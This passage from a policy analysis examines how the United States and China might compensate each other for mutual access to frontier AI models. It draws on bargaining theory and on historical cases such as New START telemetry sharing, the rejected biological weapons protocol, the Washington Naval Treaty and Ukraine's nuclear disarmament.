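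As a related concession, China could promise to keep publishing its models' weights. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American companies would therefore value the promise, but security officials might not, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model.

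**Inspection of data centres** is probably the most useful thing China could offer, because a count of its chips would show the upper limit on what its laboratories could have trained in secret. If China also benefited from a calmer rival, inspections would add to the joint gain as well as compensate the leader. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which both states declare their computing power and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, as part of a verified pause. Beijing would find one-sided inspections much harder to accept, because they would expose chip shortages and perhaps smuggling routes.

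**Curbs on distillation** would offset the leader's loss most directly. In Gan's model of diffusion, a leak from access does no lasting damage to the lead if covert copying falls by the same amount. American companies could partly check compliance themselves, because they already look for fraudulent accounts, but fewer detections might mean only that distillers had become more careful. Beijing would also have to police a practice that its commerce ministry calls common and neutral. A modest first step could be to close the proxy services that resell access to American models, without any admission about the past.

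Rare earths and tariffs are easy to adjust and stop, which makes them convenient for repeated payments. But nobody has a method for deciding how many tonnes of rare earths are worth half a month of lead in AI. The people who gain are also different from the people who lose. Lower tariffs on American crops would help farmers but not the companies whose models China had examined, and those companies would lobby against the deal, which is the kind of domestic obstacle Fearon has in mind. And if China relaxes its controls on rare earths in return for something valuable, it has a reason to impose new controls later and demand something for lifting those too. The United States could do the same with tariffs.

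Chip exports would add to the leader's loss, because Chinese laboratories could use leaked techniques sooner if they had more computing power. A chip also keeps working for years after relations break down. If Washington decided that it owed China compensation, renting out computing power in data centres outside China would be safer than selling chips, because the owner can end a lease.

**Shared safety research** compensates the leader poorly, because the leader already has more of it and would mostly be giving it away. It helps by increasing the total benefit that the two states can divide. In Gan's main example, a verified commitment by both states to match each other's safety research extends the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and secret development less tempting.

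Unlike money, several of these six currencies change the balance of power themselves. Fearon sees an advantage in this, arguing that a state that is growing stronger can sometimes reassure its rival by transferring part of its strength, as European powers did when they allowed each other compensating gains in territory. Data centre inspections and curbs on distillation would come closest to this, because they would directly reduce the advantage that China got from access, which a shipment of soybeans would not do.

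### AI and trade in the 2026 talks

The two governments already discuss AI and trade together. According to Asia Society, the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Treasury Secretary Bessent leads. This makes linkage easy to arrange, since the same official could offer tariff cuts in return for model access. The arrangement is less helpful for deciding what that access is worth. The Treasury has a small staff for this work and has not traditionally been a major player in AI, while CAISI, which could estimate what an evaluation would expose, has no authority to negotiate.

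The September summit dealt with a long list of subjects. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported the following results on trade, beside the AI incident channel:

- a two-month extension of the trade truce
- continued work on reducing tariffs on roughly $30 billion worth of goods, mostly non-sensitive ones such as farm products and holiday decorations
- a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028
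- further work on American concerns about rare earths, which China had restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs
- a Board of Trade for selected issues, which began operating that week

Nothing in that account indicates that the AI channel is conditional on trade, or that trade is conditional on the AI channel. Leaders often announce unrelated agreements at the same meeting because both want results to show. The summit is therefore evidence that the two states can negotiate on AI and trade in parallel, but not that either has exchanged a concession on one for a concession on the other. The trade concessions that ABC News described would also be poor compensation for a leak, because the truce runs for two more months and the effects of a leaked technique could last much longer.

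Beijing has raised export controls in AI talks before. After the first official AI dialogue between the American and Chinese governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Beijing does not appear to have made further talks depend on this complaint, but it could respond to a future request for access by making easing these restrictions a condition.

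Some American researchers worry that China would demand concessions merely for taking part. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think this would be a key concern in Washington even for a simple notification channel, because Beijing has sought concessions for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms. They think the strongest safeguard is for both governments to see roughly the same risks, since a government that wants the channel for its own reasons has no incentive to make its participation conditional on concessions. They see some signs of a shared view in the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model caused in both capitals and in Xi Jinping's recent warnings about losing control of technology.

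This safeguard is harder to apply to model access than to a notification channel. A notification channel exposes so little that both sides can want it without compensation, so a demand for payment would look opportunistic. Model access may cause one side a real loss, so a demand for compensation could be honest. Negotiators would struggle to tell honest demands from opportunistic ones, especially when each side's losses are secret.

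Linkage also exposes each agreement to disputes over other issues. Karson and Koh recall that China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A defence hotline became effectively unusable, although nobody had formally suspended it. If one state cut tariffs in exchange for model access, a tariff dispute could end the inspections just when both governments most needed them.

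MacCarthy suggests a narrower link, between concessions within AI. Each government is moving to keep the other's models out of its market on security grounds, which would hurt companies in both countries. He proposes letting models from any country stay on sale if they pass agreed tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese developers would accept testing in return for access to American customers. This would suit developers who want to sell abroad, but it would not cover the unreleased models that governments worry about most.

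### Why the order of payment matters

China can stop shipping rare earths or readmit distillers a week after its evaluators learn a technique, and no penalty will make the evaluators forget it. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* makes the general point that when two parties exchange favours in sequence, the one that moves first risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

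In the worked example, suppose the leader opens its models for one long visit and the trailing state promises 13 monthly payments of 0.5, or 6.5 in all. After the visit, the trailing state already has its 7 units, and paying brings it nothing more except a better reputation. The leader can foresee this commitment problem, so it may refuse a deal that would benefit both states if the trailing state could bind itself to pay.

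Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same difficulty between a rising and a declining state. Both know that a promise of restraint will be worthless once power has shifted.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a condition for when such a bargain breaks down. Let *B* be the total value of what two states have to divide, now and in the future. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each could secure at time *t* by using force, and let δ be the weight that both put on the next period. If state 1 is growing stronger, no credible offer can satisfy state 2 when

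δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much stronger state 1 will become, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, what the two states save by not fighting. State 1 can promise generous payments later, but state 2 will not believe any promise that leaves state 1 with less than it could then take for itself.

War is so destructive that avoiding it usually produces a large surplus. If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both states are patient, a shift in power causes a breakdown only if it raises one side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A failed access deal destroys much less. In the example, the surplus is 1 unit and the shift in the trailing state's favour is 7. By Powell's reasoning, the commitment problem should therefore be much harder to overcome for model access than for peace, although if a deal fails, both sides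 merely keep their models closed.

The obvious remedy is for the trailing state to compensate the leading state in advance. Kennard and colleagues find that advance compensation can offset a moderate shift in power, as long as the state that will grow stronger has enough to offer at the start. This condition matters here because several of the possible concessions only have value over time. China could ship a large stock of rare earths before a visit, but it cannot refrain from a year of distillation in advance. Compensating in advance is also risky for China, since the United States could take the rare earths and then cancel the visit.

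### Conditional access and conditional payment

The strongest reply to the commitment problem is that the states can exchange access and payment repeatedly. Frontier models go out of date within months, so the trailing state will want access to the next one. The leader can make continued access depend on continued payment, and the trailing state can stop paying if the leader ends access.

Powell discusses a model in which two states bargain over territory that itself brings military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The states still avoid war if they can make the concessions small enough. Fighting breaks out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large jump in power. This gives some support to granting AI model access in many small portions rather than one large one.

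How well such an arrangement holds can be calculated for the example. Suppose that each month the trailing state gets access worth 7 and then owes 6.5. Let δ be the chance that the arrangement survives into the next month if both sides keep to it. Paying is worthwhile if the expected future gains are at least as large as the payment saved by defaulting:

0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6.5.

This requires δ to be at least 13/14, so the arrangement holds only if the chance that it collapses for an unrelated reason stays below about 7 percent a month. Paying first would help little, because the leader would then be tempted to keep the money, and the leader's limit is only slightly looser, at about 8 percent. Rivalry makes both limits stricter. If each side counts half of the other's gain as its own loss, the trailing state also values the harm a default would do to the leader, and it keeps paying only if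 the chance of collapse is below 2.5 percent.

Relations between the United States and China may not be that stable, but the two sides can relax the requirement by shortening the rounds. With weekly access and weekly payments, each a quarter of the size, the limit becomes 7 percent a week, or about 26 percent a month. The most the leader could lose to a default would be one week's access.

The threat to stop an exchange also has to be believable. If both sides profit from the exchange, the injured party may prefer to forgive a missed payment and carry on, and the other will expect this. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, prove that payments can solve this problem if the players are patient enough and have enough wealth to transfer. For instance, a state that defaulted could pay a fine before the exchange resumed, so that the injured state would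 gain by insisting on the punishment. Egel and Vaynman mention a practical version in the Iran nuclear deal, whose "snapback" sanctions return if Iran fails to satisfy complaints about violations, without any party leaving the agreement.

The calculation assumes that each month of access is worth the same, which is only partly realistic. The trailing state would probably get much of the value from its first few thousand queries and then have less reason to keep paying. Its interest in future access would also fade if it caught up. New models would renew that interest as long as the leader kept advancing, so conditional access would be more stable in a race than during a pause.

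The leading state can easily supply capped queries and supervised tests in small portions, but a copy of the weights would give the trailing state everything on the first day, to use for as long as the model remained useful. The leading state would therefore need full compensation in advance, in a form that the trailing state could not take back.

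## What earlier unequal exchanges show about compensation

States have dealt with unequal exchanges in different ways. The United States and Russia narrowed an exchange of missile data until neither risked much. The United States refused common inspections of biological facilities. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on its rivals' bases, and Ukraine gave up nuclear warheads in return for reactor fuel, money and promises.

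### Missile test data under New START

During a test flight, a ballistic missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. A rival can use them to work out how much weight the missile can lift and how many warheads it might carry. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited both, so it largely banned encrypting telemetry and required the two sides to exchange recordings of it from nearly all their tests. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (2010) says 15 years of these recordings provided "extraordinary insight into Russian missile design".

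START expired in December 2009, and the United States wanted its replacement, New START, to continue the exchange. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, reconstructs Russia's objections from leaked American cables and the chief negotiators' books. Russia argued that counting warheads was enough, because the new treaty would not limit how much weight missiles could lift. It also objected that a full exchange would mostly expose Russian designs, because Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not. Finally, the United States had left the treaty that restricted missile defences, so it could use the data to improve its defences against Russian missiles. An equal exchange would have harmed Russia more, even though it was not the technological leader, because it had more new work to reveal.

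New START, which the two presidents signed in April 2010, provided for a small and equal exchange of telemetry. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American government commentary, explains that the two sides would agree each year on a number of launches, the same for both and never more than five. Each side would then choose which of its own launches to share. It had to start choosing before a launch, because the treaty's annex on telemetry required it to leave the signal unencrypted for any launch it might want to share. It could hide the data for all other launches.

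Semenov estimates that Russia was testing about ten missiles a year at the time, and the United States no more than five. If they had exchanged the maximum of five launches each, the United States would have shared all its tests and Russia only half, which it would have chosen itself. In practice, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, settled on one launch per country each year from 2012 to 2019.

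Under a companion to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), these recordings ran only from the ignition of the first stage until the last stage received the command to release the section carrying the warheads. The annex excluded data from the warheads. To make the recorded data usable, each side explained what every measurement meant and how to decode it.

Semenov writes that Russia's ratification law narrowed the exchange further by excluding new types of missile. American negotiators had argued that telemetry would help them assess new types, so the exchange left out the data they most wanted. Semenov also says that the recordings lacked data on stage acceleration, which made them useless for missile defence. He clearly regards the result as a Russian success, but the Senate report is broadly consistent with his account. It calls the exchange a "largely discretionary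 transparency measure" and says that both countries had wanted to avoid disclosing some of their data. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that agreeing to only one exchange a year set a bad precedent while Russia was building up its missile forces.

According to Semenov, Russia accepted telemetry only in exchange for language linking offensive and defensive weapons. This was an easy concession for Washington because the preamble acknowledges the link but sets no limits on missile defences. Egel and Vaynman describe it as only a broad mention. The Senate then declared that Russia's own statement on missile defence created no obligations for the United States.

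The telemetry may have been worth more to Washington politically than militarily. Semenov cites the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, who recalled that after senators visited the talks, she was told to do her best to get telemetry into the treaty. A government may therefore make concessions to get an exchange because its legislature wants one, even if it expects to learn little.

The exchange ended when the treaty broke down. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, and the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) lists telemetry among the obligations it stopped meeting. The United States ended its own telemetry sharing that June, Inside Defense reported. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) noted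 in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. At the end of September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Neither side could take back the recordings it had handed over, but this hardly mattered because each had given away so little.

An AI agreement on the same pattern would let each government pick one of its own models a year for the other to examine. This would be fairly easy to accept but would provide little assurance. The United States could let Russia choose the launches because New START did not depend on telemetry, and the United States also had satellites, a database of every missile and up to 18 inspections a year. An evaluator of AI models would have no comparable way to tell which models the host had left out.

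New START's inspections are a better example of how to narrow access. The inspectors picked the missile whose warheads they would count. If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a detector that measured only neutrons, because other radiation might have revealed details of a warhead's design. In 2017 the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed that any American or Russian detector found to measure anything besides neutrons had to leave the host's territory. The inspectors could therefore choose what to inspect but learned only one fact about it, whereas the telemetry exchange gave the other side plenty of data about a launch that the host chose.

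### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and still built a huge weapons programme under cover of civilian research. In 1995 the member states began to negotiate a protocol that would require them to declare relevant facilities and admit international inspectors. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text in March 2001. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a final agreement.

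On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol. The American negotiator Donald Mahley said in Geneva that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and that the United States could not support it even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

On paper, the rules were the same for every country. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the negotiators' mandate, under which the measures were to be non-discriminatory and cover all relevant facilities. But such rules affect a country more if it has more facilities, and the United States had the largest biotechnology industry in the world. It also had a large biodefence programme, and an enemy could learn from its research which diseases American troops and civilians were not protected against.

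In the second part of the American case, Mahley argued that inspectors would have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at suspicious sites abroad, as the Arms Control Association reported. This was probably his better argument. An inspector who finds nothing learns little, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before visitors arrive.

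Supporters of the protocol thought Washington was exaggerating the risks. The Arms Control Association pointed to the draft's confidentiality provisions in an editorial and called rejection a "stunning mistake". James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had testified to Congress two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would serve American interests despite its flaws (Mahley 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*). The United States had already accepted international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the industry's support, so commercial secrecy alone was not an absolute obstacle.

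However, the two American complaints are hard to satisfy together, because stricter confidentiality would have protected companies better but made the inspections even less likely to find anything. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

Nobody appears to have offered the United States, which had the most to lose from inspections, anything for its greater exposure. The draft did contain a form of compensation, but for other states. Article X of the convention promises cooperation on peaceful biology, and developing countries wanted the protocol to deliver it through technology transfer, training and help with vaccines and disease surveillance. Countries with strong biotechnology industries, including the United States, would have provided most of this. Washington also feared that the protocol would put at risk the export controls it coordinated with its allies. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed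 Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, reported that Washington would look for alternatives that did not endanger those controls.

Compensation might have worked for the commercial secrets. Member states could have insured companies against losses from a visit, although a company would have struggled to prove that an inspector was the source of a leak. Adequate compensation for an exposed weakness in biodefence is hard to imagine. And if Mahley was right that the inspections would find almost nothing, they would have produced no joint gain to fund a payment. A payment could have helped only if the supporters were right that inspections would deter cheats.

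The rejection ended the negotiations. Some observers think the talks would have failed anyway, because several other states were refusing to agree until their demands were met. More than two decades later, the convention still has no inspection system, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) was still dealing with a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. The United States kept its secrets but gained no new way to check what other countries were doing.

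Of the four cases, the biological one is the most like mutual model access. In both, the leader has the most to reveal, and civilian companies own much of what inspectors would see. Chinese experts who want developing countries to join the AI talks could also revive the demand for shared technology. But inspectors may be able to learn more from models than from biological sites. An evaluator can give a model a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds, while an inspector can't tell from an empty fermenter what it produced last month. Mahley's objection applies more to models that the host keeps hidden.

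### Fewer battleships and fewer bases

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was openly unequal. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, but Japan only 315,000 tons, 60 percent as much. France and Italy also joined, with smaller fleets.

Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of the American fleet because its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack under that rule, but at 60 percent it would have been 1.67 times the size, which was large enough.

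Japan accepted 60 percent together with a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, but Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Japan accepted similar limits on several of its own islands, including Formosa, now Taiwan. Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would have had to operate from Hawaii, more than 5,000 miles from Manila. If the distance reduced the fleet's fighting strength by 10 percent, its advantage would have fallen from 1.67 to 1.5, which Japanese planners considered the minimum for an attack. Any greater loss would have made Japan safe by that rule.

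This was a good example of issue linkage, because the bases mattered a great deal to Japan and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for them anyway. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if pressed, so Washington did not have to offer more.

The powers did not need inspections to enforce the limits on ships. Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty paper saying that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. American officials opposed inspections partly because inspections might show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

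The limits held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, though the navies built more cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers too, which infuriated Japanese officers who had wanted 70 percent in heavy cruisers. Many of them saw the lower ratios as a humiliation. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 also made war with its former partners more likely. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and then demanded equal limits. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, almost 15 years after the powers signed it.

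Japan could then build battleships again and the United States could fortify its islands, so each side recovered what it had given up, but Japan acted faster. It started work on the Yamato, one of the two largest battleships ever built, in 1937. In 1939 the US House of Representatives refused to fund improvements to Guam's harbour, and Japan captured the island within days of attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty was only partly to blame for the loss, because the United States had five years to fortify the island after the limits expired.

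The treaty suggests that two AI states can make an exchange fairer by agreeing to unequal terms, but its end shows that such terms are politically risky. Japan had accepted the lower ratio for sound military reasons, but its officers still resented it. Chinese experts already insist on equal standing, so Beijing might find openly unequal access hard to defend at home even if it gained from the deal.

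### Reactor fuel for Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow still controlled their launch. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a statement under which Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia to be dismantled.

The terms were unequal because only Ukraine gave up weapons. In return, Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, which produced about a third of its electricity. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million in aid for disarmament and advanced Russia $60 million towards the work. In the first ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads, or at most half a tonne of uranium per warhead. In December 1994 the United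 States, Britain and Russia added security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

The material part of the bargain worked. Russia delivered the fuel, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Each side could watch the other's shipments and stop its own if the other's failed to arrive.

Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By then, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. The memorandum committed the United States and Britain to consult if questions arose about its promises, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. It did not require them to defend Ukraine. Both countries later imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine arms, which was more than the memorandum required but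 much less than Ukraine needed to be secure.

Ukraine faced the commitment problem. It could enforce the fuel deliveries while it still had warheads, but the promise of peace had to hold long after it had given up the last one. This does not prove that Ukraine should have refused the bargain. Keeping the weapons would have required it to gain control of them, maintain them at great expense and endure isolation from the countries whose aid it needed. The fuel and the aid were also worth having in themselves.

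In an access agreement, a Chinese promise not to use what evaluators learned would be like the Budapest assurances, while payments made during the visit would be more like the fuel.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to the most advanced chips as an incentive for AI oversight. Only countries whose regulation of advanced AI had passed international checks could import them. Like reactor fuel, chips are easy to count and to deliver in stages. But a power station needs new fuel every few years, so a fuel supplier keeps more influence than a chip seller. Chips are also ready to use on delivery, while reactor fuel needed further enrichment before it was suitable for bombs.

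### What states can count and what they can take back

The cases differ in whether the receiving side could count what it got and whether the giving side could get it back. Mutual model access is in the last row for comparison.

| Case | What the more exposed side gave | Can the other side count it? | Can the giver recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START telemetry | Recordings of Russian missile tests | Yes | No |
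| Biological protocol (rejected) | A view of American laboratories and factories | Visits yes, lessons learned no | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Ships that Japan did not build | Yes | Yes, by building them later |
| Ukraine's disarmament | Warheads | Yes | No |
| Mutual model access | American capability and technique | Queries yes, lessons learned no | No |

The naval bargain lasted as long as it did partly because both sides could reverse it. If Japan had started building too many battleships, the United States could have built more of its own and begun fortifying its islands. Ukraine could not get its warheads back, but it could check the number it sent against the fuel it received. The leader in an access agreement could not count the techniques that the trailing state's evaluators had learned, or take them back.

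New START shows that rivals can exchange knowledge safely if they choose knowledge that matters little. The much fuller exchange under its predecessor, START, is a more worrying example. It was tolerable partly because a separate treaty restricted missile defences, so neither side could make much use of what it learned about the other's missiles. When the United States left that treaty in 2002, the restriction ended but the American government still had the recordings. A cap on computing power could similarly limit how far China could use American techniques, but China would keep those techniques if it later abandoned the cap.

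These older bargains also concerned technologies that changed slowly. Under New START, the two sides had up to 120 days into each year to discuss which of the previous year's launches to share data on, then another 60 days to hand over the recordings. Data from a January test could therefore arrive about 18 months later and still describe a missile in service. If China trails by about half a year, an American AI model that old would be well behind what China could already build. Sharing it would be fairly safe for the United States, but Beijing would learn almost nothing from it about the models it had reason to fear.

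The cases also differ in ownership. The battleships, missiles and warheads belonged to governments, which could trade them for fuel or security. Most of the laboratories in the biological case belonged to companies, as do the leading AI models. A concession to the US government would not compensate the developer, so the government would have to pay the developer or force it to take part.
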